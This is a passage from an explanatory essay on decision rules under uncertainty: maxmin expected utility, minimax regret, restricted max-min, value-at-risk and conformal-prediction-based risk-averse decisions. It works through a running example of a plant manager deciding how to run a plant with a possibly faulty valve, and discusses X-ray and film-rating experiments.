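Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, turned this kind of caution into a decision rule. The agent holds a set P of probability distributions instead of one. For each action, it finds the lowest expected reward that any distribution in the set gives, and it chooses the action for which that lowest figure is highest:

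choose a to maximise: the minimum, over p in P, of Σ p(s) × u(a,s)

This is the expected-reward rule if P contains one distribution, and Wald's rule if P contains every distribution over the states, because the minimum expected reward is then the reward in the worst state. In most real cases, P is somewhere between these extremes.

Suppose the manager knows only that the probability of the ruinous state is between 0.5% and 2%. The probability of the faulty state is still 9%, and the benign state has the remaining probability.

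| Action | Average at 0.5% | Average at 2% | Lowest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 79.1 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| Careful | 57.8 | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| Stop | 10 | 10 | 10 |

She runs Careful. In this example, only the upper end of the range affects her choice. If the upper end were below 1.25%, she would run Fast. She would shut the plant down only if the upper end were above about 18.9%.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also showed which preferences lead to this rule. They weakened the independence condition behind averaging, so that it applies only when the agent mixes both options with something that gives the same reward in every state. They added a condition that a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either one. Mixing can help with Ellsberg's urn, where the chance of winning a bet on black or a bet on yellow could be as low as zero. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between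 the two bets wins with probability 1/3, whatever the proportion of black and yellow. From these and some more familiar conditions, they proved that the agent must act as if it had a set of distributions and maximised the lowest expected reward across them.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* connects the rule with a more demanding standard. Choosing one option over another is "objectively rational" if the chosen option's expected reward is at least as high as the other's under every distribution in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected reward is at least as high as the other's lowest. For the manager, both Fast and Careful beat Stop at every probability in the range, so she can defend running the plant to anyone who accepts the range. Her choice of Careful over Fast is only subjectively rational.

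### Why a range may be more honest than a number

The strongest argument for the rule is that nobody may be able to justify one exact probability. The manager could try to be neutral by spreading her belief evenly between 0.5% and 2%. Her average is then 1.25%, where Fast and Careful tie. But she could instead spread it evenly over the odds, from one in 50 to one in 200. Her average is then about 0.92%, and Fast is the better choice. Her decision therefore depends on which method she uses, and her records give her no reason to prefer either.

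A hospital may learn from trials exactly how well a drug works in other countries without learning how far the results carry over to its own patients. *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide, 2023) points out that in such cases the data never change an agent's initial beliefs about what the data can't reveal. An averaging agent's choice can therefore depend on those beliefs however many patients enter the trials.

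The max-min agent gets a guarantee in return for its caution. If the true probability is within the manager's range, Careful earns at least 53.9 on average, while Fast could average as little as 32.6. The manager doesn't have to know where in the range the true probability lies, or defend a guess about it. But the guarantee may not hold if the true probability is outside the range, and it covers the average result, not the result on a particular day.

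Vanessa Kosoy's research programme, *infra-Bayesianism*, applies the same idea to agents learning in a world too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. Each hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions for what may follow each action. The true distribution may be a different member of the set each time, and may depend on what the agent did before. A household robot might have good probabilities for how a cup slides across a table but only a set for what the people around it will do. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) proved limits on how much reward such an agent loses while it learns, compared with the best reward that a true hypothesis guarantees. For tasks that repeat in episodes, with finitely many situations and actions, their bound on the total loss after T episodes grows roughly as T^(1/2), while the best earlier bound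 grew as T^(2/3). Ignoring other factors, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000 after a million episodes. For a simpler kind of problem, they replaced a bound that grows with the square of the number of dimensions with one that grows in proportion to that number. The results show how much experience is enough, but the algorithm needs too much computation for large problems, so it remains open whether a real machine could make such good use of that experience.

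### Improbable disasters, lost benefits and refused bets

Wald's rule would have the manager stop even if valves seized one time in a billion. When John Rawls used max-min in political philosophy, economists objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would choose this way. Defenders usually reply that the objection depends on known probabilities, while the rule is for cases in which nobody knows them. This is fair, but such complete ignorance is rare. Engineers who can't say whether a valve fails one time in 50 or one time in 200 still know that it doesn't fail half the time.

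The version with a set of distributions largely avoids this objection, since a manager whose range ends at one in a billion would run Fast. But in the plant example, her choice still depends only on the highest probability in the range. She would make the same choice if the range ran from one in a million to 2%, although that range includes much lower probabilities of catastrophe. She also has to decide which probabilities are credible enough to include, much as she would if she restricted max-min to sufficiently probable states.

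A manager who follows max-min can also give up large benefits to avoid trivial losses. Suppose a seized valve only spoiled the batch, so that Fast and Careful each earned 9 in that state. Stop earns 10, so the manager would still stop, giving up a likely reward of 100 to avoid a small chance of earning one point less.

Rawls thought max-min suited choices in which the probabilities are unreliable, the agent cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options could turn out intolerably badly, so he didn't recommend it for cases like this. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has argued that climate change and genetically modified crops meet these conditions. His argument would be easier to accept if precautions had few drawbacks. But steep cuts in emissions can raise energy prices and push people into poverty, and a ban on modified crops could take food from people who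 are already hungry. When a precaution has almost no drawbacks and removes a possible catastrophe, nearly every rule recommends it, so max-min adds little.

Precautions can also be dangerous. Suppose the plant makes chlorine for a city's drinking water. The worst case of stopping production is then an outbreak of disease, and Wald's rule compares the outbreak with the explosion regardless of how likely either is. A government that faced dozens of possible catastrophes of unknown probability could spend its whole budget on preventing a few of them and have nothing left for lesser harms that are almost certain to happen. A defender of the rule can rightly reply that the agent should include these side effects in the table. But once every row contains some conceivable disaster, the rule only ranks the disasters by how terrible they are, and even rough probabilities would be a better guide.

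An agent who follows the rule also refuses bets that look excellent. Suppose a $1 bet pays $1,000 if the ball drawn from the urn of red, black and yellow balls is black. The urn may contain no black balls, so the worst possible expected result is a loss of $1, and the agent refuses. The agent also refuses the same bet on yellow, and would refuse either bet on its own even if the prize were a billion dollars. Yet the agent would accept the two bets together, because they cost $2 and win $1,000 with probability 2/3.

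Refusing makes sense if the person offering the bet has looked inside the urn and chooses which colour to offer. But an averaging agent can allow for that too, by treating the offer as evidence. A better defence is that the refusals depend on the agent's set of probabilities including exactly zero. An agent who is sure that the urn holds at least one black ball will value the $1,000 bet at $10 or more and accept it.

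A related complaint is that max-min expected reward protects an agent only from being wrong about the probabilities. An agent using it still takes ordinary gambles just as an averaging agent does. If the manager's range ran from 0.5% to 1.2%, she would run Fast and accept the chance of a burst vessel. Critics conclude that people who fear ruin should give it a lower reward and then average. This accounts for fear of ruin, but not for the manager's uncertainty about the probability. If she lowers the reward for a burst from −3,000 to −4,000, Fast and Careful tie at about 0.92% instead of 1.25%, but she still doesn't know whether the actual probability is above or below that.

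The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that gives some weight to both the worst and the best end of the range. If the manager gives 75% of the weight to an action's lowest average and 25% to its highest, she makes the same choice as a max-min agent with a range of 0.5% to 1.625%. A less pessimistic agent can therefore keep the max-min rule and use a smaller set. If the manager gave less than half the weight to the lowest average, she would run Fast. Grünwald and Halpern add that the max-min rule is often less pessimistic than people think, because it frequently leads to the same choice as averaging over a distribution built on as few assumptions as possible.

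### Minimax regret

Max-min judges an action by its worst result even if every alternative would have done badly too. Minimax regret avoids this because it counts only the shortfall from the best action in each state. The economist Charles Manski favours it for choosing medical treatments and public policies. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* explains that when a sample is used to choose between two treatments, the regret in each state is the probability of choosing the wrong treatment multiplied by the loss from doing so.

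The difference is clearest when the agent can collect evidence. Suppose the manager knows the inspectors' pass rates for the three states (90%, 45% and 20%) but has no prior probabilities for the states. She must write her instructions before the report arrives.

| Plan | Benign | Faulty | Ruinous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop whatever the report | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Careful after a pass, Stop after a fail | 55 | 28 | −32 | 45 |

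The middle columns give the average reward in each state. Wald's rule favours stopping whatever the report, because the other plan averages −32 if the valve has seized. It would do so with any inspector who ever passed a seized valve, however rarely. Minimax regret favours the second plan, whose largest regret is the smallest among the nine plans that fix one action for each report. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) cites several earlier findings that plain minimax gives trivial advice about treatments, which may be to do nothing whatever the data show.

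An agent can also apply minimax regret to a range of probabilities. With the manager's range of 0.5% to 2%, Fast falls short of Careful by 21.3 at 2%, and Careful falls short of Fast by the same amount at 0.5%. Stop's largest shortfall is 69.1. Fast and Careful therefore tie under minimax regret, although max-min clearly favoured Careful. If the range ended at 1.5% instead, max-min would still favour Careful, but minimax regret would favour Fast, whose largest shortfall would drop to 7.1.

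If the agent can split its choice, doing so is a natural way to resolve a tie like this. A company with many such plants could run half of them Fast and half Careful, which would cut the largest average regret per plant to 10.65. Manski recommends this kind of diversification when a planner can give different treatments to different people. It limits the harm from choosing the wrong treatment, but it means that some people will get that treatment. In Manski's example, max-min gives no reason to diversify and assigns everyone to the treatment with the higher lower bound.

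Minimax regret is also flawed, because adding an option that the manager would reject can change her choice among the others. Suppose she goes back to the original table, without an inspection, and discovers that she could run the plant above its rated pressure. This would earn 250 if the valve is sound, nothing if it sticks and −10,000 if it has seized. She would reject this option because its largest regret is 10,010. But the possible 250 raises the largest regret for Stop from 90 to 240, while the largest regret for Careful stays at 210, so she switches from Stop to Careful. This never happens under max-min, because an action's worst result does not depend on what other options are available.

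### Plans that change when the evidence arrives

An agent that guards against the worst member of a set often has reason to abandon its plan when the evidence arrives, unlike an agent that averages over the set.

Suppose the manager knows that the chance of a seized valve is exactly 1% and the chance of a sticking one is 9%. The control panel has an old warning light that is on half the time, and nobody remembers what it is connected to. A valve is equally likely to be sticking whether the light is on or off. But seized valves may occur only when it is on, only when it is off, or independently of it.

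Before she looks, her best plan is to run Fast whatever the light shows, because that averages 63.6 however the light works. If she looks and the light is on, the chance of a seized valve could be anything from 0 to 2%. Fast could then average as little as 32.6 and Careful as little as 53.9, so she runs Careful. The range and her choice are the same if the light is off, so she knows in advance that looking will change her mind. She would give up as much as 7.1 points on average to have someone cover the light, because running Careful in both cases averages 56.5.

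Grünwald and Halpern explain the reversal with two games. In one, the opponent decides how the light works before it comes on or stays off, and Fast is right throughout. In the other, the opponent sees the light first and then chooses the least convenient explanation, and Careful is right throughout. On their account, the choice reverses because the game has changed, so it isn't inconsistent. This explains what went wrong, but a manager with no opponent still has to decide which game to prepare for.

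Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider gave the most general form of a condition that prevents such reversals. The set must be *rectangular*, meaning it must include every combination of the probabilities the agent allows for the observation and those it allows after each observation. The manager's set isn't rectangular. It allows a 2% chance of a seized valve when the light is on, and 2% when it is off, but never both, because the overall chance is 1%. If she adds the missing combinations, she will plan to run Careful from the start and stick to it, but her set will no longer fix the overall chance at 1%, which was the one thing she knew for certain.

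Aradillas Fernández and colleagues found similar disagreements in treatment choices, using regret instead of reward. In one of their models, a planner has an estimate from a study, but the effect in the target population may differ from the study's true effect by up to a fixed amount. Suppose the study's true effect is equally likely to be 2 or −2, the target population's effect may differ from it by up to 3, and the estimate has a standard error of 2.5. By their formulas, the best plan before the data arrive is to treat everyone if the estimate is positive and nobody if it is negative. Once the estimate is known, however, the best choice is to treat five sixths of the population if it is positive and one sixth if it is negative.

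The two answers agree if the difference between the populations can't exceed 2, because the sign of the study's effect then determines whether the treatment helps. Otherwise they disagree, and larger studies don't resolve the disagreement. If the planner has to treat everyone or nobody, the answers may agree for a small study but disagree as the study grows, because knowing the study's effect precisely still leaves the effect in the target population uncertain.

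Christensen and colleagues offer a workable compromise for an agent that has to act after seeing the data. The agent averages over what the data can determine, such as the effects in the populations studied, and guards against the worst case only for what the data can't determine, such as how far those effects carry over to other populations. The researchers applied this method to 14 trials of job training programmes to assess whether Germany should have offered one to young people in 2010. For some groups, its recommendations differed from those of a simpler method that treats the trials' estimates as exact.

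## The case for guarding only against sufficiently probable states

Wald's rule has the manager stop however rarely valves seize. The *restricted max-min rule* avoids this by applying max-min only to the states in a retained set C, so she should

choose a to maximise: the minimum, over s in C, of u(a,s)

C can also contain rival hypotheses instead of states, but then misleading evidence might remove the true hypothesis. When the posterior is fixed, the manager only has to decide which states to keep.

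### Three ways to build the retained set

The simplest method is a fixed cut-off, where the manager considers only the states whose probability is at least some number c. As c rises, her choice changes twice under the posterior she reached after the valve passed its inspection.

| Cut-off c | States kept | Choice | Worst reward among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.01 | All three | Stop | 10 |
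| Above 0.01, up to 0.09 | Benign, faulty | Careful | 50 |
| Above 0.09, up to 0.90 | Benign | Fast | 100 |

If the cut-off is above 0.90, no state is left, and the rule gives no answer. The same can happen at a low cut-off if the list of states is long, as in Pruss's game.

A fixed cut-off also does not limit the total probability that the manager ignores. If the vessel could burst for six unrelated reasons, each with a probability of 0.01, a manager using a cut-off of 0.05 would ignore about a 6% chance of ruin.

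To limit the total, she can add states to the set, most probable first, until the set covers a chosen share of the posterior. With a share of 95%, she keeps the benign and faulty states from the original table, which together cover 99%, and runs Careful. She would run Fast if the share were 90% or less and stop if it were above 99%. In the plant with six ruinous faults, the benign and faulty states cover only 94%, so she also has to keep one of the ruinous states, and she stops. A set built to contain the true state with at least a stated probability is called a *prediction set*.

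The last method also takes the rewards into account. Among all the sets that cover 95% of the posterior, the manager uses the one in which the max-min action has the highest worst reward. In the original table, this is again the set of benign and faulty states. But suppose another valve is benign with a probability of 0.91, ruinous with 0.05 and faulty with 0.04. If she adds the most probable states first, she stops at the benign and ruinous states and can guarantee only 10. The benign and faulty states also cover 95%, and in that set Careful earns at least 50. This method therefore leaves out the ruinous state, although it is more probable than the faulty one, because dropping the worst state raises the guarantee most.

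### The argument for a threshold

The restricted rule needs much less precise information than the expected-reward rule, under which the manager had to know whether the chance of a seized valve was above or below 1.25%. With a cut-off of 5% and the faulty state still at 9%, she runs Careful if that chance is anywhere from one in a billion to 4.9%, so her estimate of 1% could be almost five times too low without changing her choice. As with plain max-min, she also needs only a ranking of the results.

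Under the rule, she also ignores states with tiny probabilities. Pascal's mugger cannot sway her, however large his threat, because the state in which he carries it out never enters the retained set. Nicolausian discounting has the same advantage, but only restricted max-min guards against the sticking valve. Her choice still depends on the evidence. If the valve fails inspection, the probability of the ruinous state rises to 16%, the state enters the set, and she stops.

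Philosophers who defend precaution in public policy have reached a similar position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes the most prominent example, Gardiner's 2006 Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle. It applies max-min only when Rawls's conditions hold, including that probabilities are unreliable, and when the threats are realistic. Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. In his view, people who disagree about precautions against climate change mostly accept the principle but disagree about whether its conditions hold, such as which outcomes are unacceptable.

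Two of these conditions, that nobody can give reliable probabilities and that someone can tell which threats are realistic, seem to conflict but can both hold. An engineer may be confident that a fault is likelier than one in a thousand without knowing whether its probability is 1% or 3%. That is enough to apply a rough threshold, but not to calculate an average. Where even rough probabilities are missing, David Resnik would judge a threat's plausibility by criteria such as coherence, precedent, analogy and explanatory power. He distinguishes plausibility from probability, and allows that a plausible threat may be almost impossible. An agent could use these criteria to build a retained set without any numbers, but two careful committees could easily build different ones.

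Others doubt that Gardiner has found the core of precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of navigation practices together match people's intuitions better than his principle does. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that a wish to avoid risk supports precaution better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does, and it defends giving worst cases extra attention without ignoring other outcomes. If that is right, precaution can make sense even when the probabilities are known, and Gardiner's condition that they be unreliable is unnecessary.

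The principle is also harder to apply when the precaution is uncertain. In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) examine Henry Shue's use of Rawls's argument to support rapid cuts in emissions. Rawls's choosers compare two well-defined options, one of which has an acceptable worst result. Steigleder and his co-authors reply that nobody yet knows in enough detail what a carbon-free global energy system would look like or how to build it in time, so nobody can assume that its worst result is acceptable. A rule that guards only against sufficiently probable states solves part of this problem, because it ignores far-fetched dangers of taking the precaution as well as far-fetched dangers of not taking it. It helps much less if both options could realistically lead to catastrophe.

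### Why coverage gives a guarantee

The restricted rule is better justified when the retained set covers a known share of the posterior, because it then maximises *value-at-risk*, which banks have long used to measure risk. An action's value-at-risk at 95% is the highest reward that it has at least a 95% chance of reaching or exceeding. Fast has only a 90% chance of earning 100, but it has a 99% chance of earning at least 40, so its value-at-risk is 40. Careful's is 50 and Stop's is 10. A manager who wants the highest value-at-risk therefore runs Careful, as she did when she kept only the benign and faulty states.

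Simeone proves in two steps that this agreement is not a coincidence. Let C be any set that contains the true state with a probability of at least 95%, let a be the max-min action for C, and let m be the worst reward a earns in C. Since a earns at least m whenever the true state is in C, it earns at least m with a probability of at least 95%. Its value-at-risk is therefore at least m.

For any action b with value-at-risk v, the states in which b earns at least v have a total probability of at least 95%, by the definition of value-at-risk. These states therefore form a covering set that guarantees at least v. The first step shows that no covering set can guarantee more than the highest value-at-risk of any action. The best covering set therefore guarantees exactly that amount, and the max-min action for this set has the highest value-at-risk.

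An agent with this aim can therefore work from a well-chosen set instead of the whole posterior. A badly chosen set is still safe, but it gives up reward. For example, the set of all three states covers 100% of the posterior and leads the manager to Stop, which guarantees only 10.

The guarantee depends on accurate probabilities. If 7% of valves like this one have seized, the benign and faulty states together cover only 93% of cases, and the manager's 95% guarantee is false.

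### When coverage holds only on average

*Conformal prediction* is a family of methods for building prediction sets without trusting anyone's probabilities. These methods check a model's estimates against past cases with known outcomes and widen the sets until they contain the truth often enough. But the resulting coverage is an average over all cases. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that no method can ensure 95% coverage for each individual observation without assumptions about how the data arise.

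At the plant, inspectors pass 80% of valves and fail 20%. The set of benign and faulty states covers 99% of the posterior after a pass but 84% after a fail. Its average coverage is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 84% = 96%, so it qualifies as a 95% set. A manager who used it for every plant would run Careful even after a failed inspection. She could truthfully say that her plants earn at least 50 in 95% of cases, although the valve has seized in 16% of the plants that failed inspection. Hullman and her co-authors found applied papers that wrongly describe such guarantees as "personalized".

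In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) worked out how much of the link with value-at-risk holds. They consider an agent that attaches a guaranteed reward to each case and wants the highest average guaranteed reward, provided the guarantee holds in at least 95% of cases overall. They prove that an agent that knows the full distribution loses nothing by first reducing it to well-chosen prediction sets and then applying max-min to each set. If an agent knows only the sets and their average coverage, and the sets miss the truth less than half the time, they show that max-min is its best policy against the least favourable distribution consistent with what it knows.

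Risk-Averse Calibration, their algorithm for putting this into practice, starts with a model that estimates the probability of each state in each case. For every level of coverage, it finds the highest reward that some action would reach with that probability. After a passed inspection, for instance, the manager could guarantee a reward of 100 with 90% coverage, 50 with 99%, or 10 with full coverage.

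Next, the algorithm decides how much coverage each case should get. It applies a single exchange rate between guaranteed reward and coverage to every case, so it adds coverage where each extra point lowers the reward least. After a failed inspection, adding the ruinous state to the other two raises coverage by 16 percentage points and lowers the guaranteed reward by 40, or 2.5 per point. After a pass, adding the faulty state to the benign one raises coverage by 9 points and lowers the reward by 50, or about 5.6 per point. As the amount of reward the algorithm will give up per point rises, it adds the ruinous state after a fail before it adds the faulty state after a pass. Requiring only average coverage would have let the manager ignore seized valves after a failed inspection, but this procedure tends to protect the cases where protection lowers the guaranteed reward least per point of coverage.

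Finally, the algorithm sets the exchange rate using past cases that were not used to train the model. For a new case, it treats each possible state in turn as the true one. It finds the lowest rate at which the sets contain the true state in at least 95% of the cases, including the new one, and keeps the state being tested if the new case's set contains it at that rate. The agent then applies max-min to the remaining states.

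Kiyani and his co-authors prove that the resulting guarantee holds on average whenever the new case is *exchangeable* with the past ones, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. An inaccurate model lowers the guaranteed rewards, but the guarantees still hold as often as promised. Exchangeability can fail if the plant starts buying valves from a different maker.

These sets can include a less likely state while leaving out a more likely one. Suppose three states have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. One action earns 10 in the 50% and 20% states and nothing in the 30% state. A second action earns 8 in the 50% and 30% states and nothing in the 20% state. The best set with 70% coverage contains the 50% and 20% states, where the first action guarantees 10. The best set with 80% coverage contains the 50% and 30% states, where the second action guarantees 8. Requiring more coverage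 therefore removes the 20% state from the best set.

A prediction set designed to give the best guarantee may omit a condition precisely because it is dangerous. This is harmless if a machine applies max-min to the set, but people may use the set differently. Hullman and her co-authors describe interviews in which clinicians said they would use prediction sets to rule out dangerous conditions before choosing a treatment. Using this kind of set that way would be a serious mistake. A prediction set also doesn't show which of its members are more credible, so a doctor who doesn't want to plan for the worst has little basis for choosing a treatment.

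### Tests on X-rays and film ratings

Kiyani and his co-authors tested the algorithm on a public collection of chest X-rays. They trained an image classifier on 70% of the images, used 10% to calibrate the sets and tested the decisions on the remaining 20%. With some help from AI, they drew up a table of rewards for four possible responses.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
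|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Experiments compared Risk-Averse Calibration with a policy that calibrated the classifier's probabilities and then chose the action with the highest average reward. The averaging policy took no action in more than 60% of COVID-19 cases. With 98% coverage, Risk-Averse Calibration took no action in fewer than 10% of them, and its average reward over all patients was less than 5% lower. It also guaranteed higher rewards than other ways of building prediction sets at every coverage level tested.

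The improvement is large, but part of it is due to the classifier and the reward table. With these rewards, averaging ranks no action above more tests only if the probability of normal lungs is above about 54%. The classifier's calibrated probability of normal lungs must therefore have been that high in more than 60% of the COVID-19 cases, and a cautious rule would have had fewer errors to correct if the classifier had recognised the disease more often. In the table, missing a case of COVID-19 is also only slightly worse than giving antibiotics to a healthy person, with a loss of 10 against 8. If doctors think a missed case is much worse, they can give it a lower reward, which will make the averaging policy more cautious too.

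The second test used film ratings from one to five stars. Recommending a film earned its rating minus 3, and not recommending it earned 0. With 95% coverage, the algorithm recommended 75% fewer films that the user had rated 1 or 2 than the averaging policy did. Its average reward was 15% lower, a larger relative drop than in the X-ray test.

Average coverage can hide problems with particular actions. In a later paper, *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) point out that surgery might fail far too often while safer treatments keep the overall average on target. They modified the algorithm so that the guarantee holds separately for the patients who receive each action. This is difficult because the sets determine which action each patient receives, and the patients who receive an action determine how wide its sets must be.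 On the X-rays, only the modified version met the 95% target for every action. It chose quarantine for 2.72% of patients, which the other methods never chose. In exchange, it guaranteed slightly lower rewards than the original algorithm.

Zhu and her co-authors also report that the original algorithm kept 3.25 of the four conditions on average, and the modified one kept 3.37. The restriction helps only to the extent that the evidence lets the agent exclude conditions, and an average of 3.25 means that the original algorithm excluded none for at least a quarter of the patients. For those patients, it did the same as plain max-min, which with these rewards would order more tests for everyone.

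### Losses outside the retained set

Once the manager has dropped a state, the losses in that state no longer affect her choice. Suppose that running Careful with a seized valve would earn −1,000,000 instead of −200. At a cut-off of 0.05, she still runs Careful, even though its average reward is now −9,941.5, compared with 63.6 for Fast and 10 for Stop.

Value-at-risk has the same defect. Careful still earns at least 50 with 99% probability, so its 95% value-at-risk stays at 50 however large the loss is in the remaining 1% of cases.

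Because value-at-risk at 95% leaves out the worst 5% of outcomes, it can even make concentrating a risk look better than spreading it. Suppose an investor can put all her money into one plant, with a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise no loss, or split it equally between two such plants that fail independently, losing 50 for each that fails. With one plant, she has a 96% chance of no loss, so her value-at-risk is 0. With two, the chance is about 92%, so her value-at-risk is −50. Value-at-risk therefore favours the single plant, although splitting the money cuts the chance of losing the full 100 from 4% to 0.16%.

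Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, propose a remedy that keeps the prediction set but also counts what lies outside it. Let α be the largest probability that the true state is outside, such as 0.05. They imagine an opponent who may choose any probabilities that give the set at least 1 − α. The opponent puts 1 − α on the action's worst state inside the set and, if there is a worse state outside, puts α on that. The action's score is then

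(1 − α) × worst reward inside + α × worst reward outside

If nothing outside is worse, the score is simply the worst reward inside. For the plant, with the benign and faulty states in the set and α at 0.05, the scores are:

| Action | Worst reward inside | Worst reward outside | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40 | −3,000 | −112 |
| Careful | 50 | −200 | 37.5 |
| Stop | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The manager still runs Careful, but she would stop if the reward for running Careful with a seized valve fell below −750. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with the set of all distributions that give the prediction set a probability of at least 95%.

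Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray experiment with this rule. With losses that matched the original rewards, it made fewer critical mistakes than Risk-Averse Calibration but had a slightly higher average loss. They then multiplied the losses for severe mistakes by ten. Risk-Averse Calibration made critical mistakes about as often as before, and its average loss rose sharply as they lowered the required coverage. The new rule almost eliminated critical mistakes, and its average loss was close to that of the averaging policy, which also took the larger losses into account. They found a similar pattern in a simplified driving task based on street photographs, where the losses of Risk-Averse Calibration began to rise once its sets were allowed to miss the truth more than about 3% of the time.

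But the remedy has a drawback, because it gives the worst state outside the set a weight of 5%, however improbable that state is. Suppose there were also a one-in-a-billion state in which Careful earned −800 and Stop still earned 10. The score for Careful would fall to 7.5, and the manager would stop. An averaging agent would give that state almost no weight. The rule makes sense for an agent that knows only the set and its coverage, but a manager with even a rough posterior would be ignoring what she knows about the states outside the set.

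A sharp boundary also produces abrupt changes. At a cut-off of 0.05, the manager runs Careful if the chance of a seized valve is just below 5% and stops if it is just above. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) reports this kind of jump in a simulated radio transmitter aiming at a phone whose estimated direction was off by three degrees to one side or the other. Using value-at-risk at 70%, the transmitter aimed roughly midway between the two possible directions until one of them had a probability of 70%, then suddenly aimed for that direction alone. A policy based on *conditional value-at-risk*, the average result over a chosen worst fraction of cases, shifted gradually.

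### The same facts, described differently

With a fixed cut-off, the manager's choice also depends on how she describes the states. If she lists the sticking valve as two faults with probability 0.045 each, as in the earlier example, she drops both and switches from Careful to Fast, although nothing about her situation has changed.

She could also group sticking and seized valves into a single state, "defective", and plan for the worst that a defective valve can do. This state has a probability of 0.10, so she would keep it and stop. The same valve and probabilities can therefore lead to any of the three actions.

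Merging states in which each action earns the same reward would make the sticking valve a single state again, but Kosonen used lottery tickets to show that this fix can lead to circular preferences.

Adding the most probable states first, until they cover 95% of the posterior, makes the choice depend less on how the states are divided. Splitting the faulty state in two doesn't change the choice here, because the benign state and one half cover only 94.5%, so the manager has to keep the other half too. But splitting can change the order in which she adds the states. If the valve is benign with probability 0.91, ruinous with 0.05 and faulty with 0.04, she keeps the benign and ruinous states and stops. If she divides the ruinous state into two causes of 0.025 each, the faulty state moves ahead of both. The set then reaches 95% without either cause, so she runs Careful and no longer guards against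 ruin, even though its total probability hasn't changed.

Value-at-risk avoids this problem because it depends only on how probable each level of reward is. To find Careful's value-at-risk, the manager adds up the probabilities of all the states in which it earns at least 50. A sticking valve contributes 0.09 to that total whether she lists it as one state or as a hundred. Choosing the set with the best guarantee also avoids the problem, since it is equivalent to maximising value-at-risk. But because the total includes only probabilities, value-at-risk does not reflect how far the remaining rewards fall below 50.

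The objection that small risks add up still applies to value-at-risk, because the rule depends on where one decision ends and the next begins. Suppose a company owns 100 plants like the manager's, with independent valves, and runs all of them Careful. Each plant has a 99% chance of earning at least 50, which is above the 95% target. Yet the chance that at least one valve has seized is 63%, and a set that covers 95% of the possibilities for the whole company has to allow for three seized valves. If the company checks each plant separately, every plant meets the target and nobody plans for a loss that the company should expect.

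## The case for combining average reward with a limit on bad outcomes

A manager who guards only against sufficiently probable states ignores how bad the others are. If she maximizes average reward instead, she counts them, but she can't separately control how much risk of ruin she accepts for a higher average. Another family of rules keeps average reward as a goal and adds a second measure for bad outcomes, so she has to decide explicitly how much of one to give up for the other. The second measure may be the worst result, the probability of failure, or the average over the worst cases.

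### Weighing the average against the worst case

Ellsberg proposed a rule of this kind in 1961 to explain how people bet on his urns. The agent gives each action the score

w × average reward + (1 − w) × worst reward

and takes the action with the highest score. The weight w, between 0 and 1, reflects the agent's confidence in its probabilities. At w = 1 this is the expected-reward rule, and at w = 0 it is max-min.

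If "worst reward" means the lowest entry in an action's row, the manager stops when w is below about 0.819, runs Careful when w is between 0.819 and 0.997, and runs Fast when w is higher.

| Weight on the average | Fast | Careful | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −702.3 | −7.6 | 10 |
| 0.90 | −242.8 | 30.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 33.0 | 53.9 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 60.5 | 56.2 | 10 |

The rule chooses Fast only when the weight on the average is very close to 1, because the burst vessel scores far below every other outcome in the table. Moving one hundredth of the weight from the average to the worst case lowers Fast's score by about 31 points and Careful's by less than 3.

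In this form the rule shares a fault with max-min, because it gives the worst entry the same weight however improbable it is. With w at 0.98, the manager would run Careful even if valves seized one time in a billion. Ellsberg's own version largely avoids this because its "worst" is the lowest average reward under any probabilities the agent finds reasonable. Gilboa and Schmeidler later used that quantity alone. If the manager's best estimate of the chance of ruin is 1% and her reasonable range is 0.5% to 2%, she runs Careful when w is below 0.75 and Fast when it is above. At 0.75 she acts as if the chance were 1.25%, which is the switching point.

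The rule also fits the bets on the urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones. Suppose someone's best guess is that the three colours are equally common, and w is 1/4. A bet on red then counts as a 1/3 chance of winning, but a bet on black counts as only 1/12, because there may be no black balls. "Black or yellow" counts as 2/3 and "red or yellow" as 5/12. The person therefore prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as many people do. Ellsberg also noticed that many people would rather bet on red from an urn known to hold 49 red balls and 51 black ones than from an urn with an unknown mixture, but would switch to the unknown urn if the known odds became bad enough. A pure max-min agent who thought the unknown urn might hold no red balls would never switch.

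Hurwicz's compromise looks similar but uses less information. In its original form, which *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) writes out, the score is

α × best reward + (1 − α) × worst reward

With this score, the manager runs Careful if α is between about 0.808 and 0.986. But the score doesn't use probabilities, so the inspector's report doesn't change it. With Ellsberg's score and w at 0.9, she runs Careful after a pass and stops after a fail, because the fail lowers Careful's average from 56.5 to 14.

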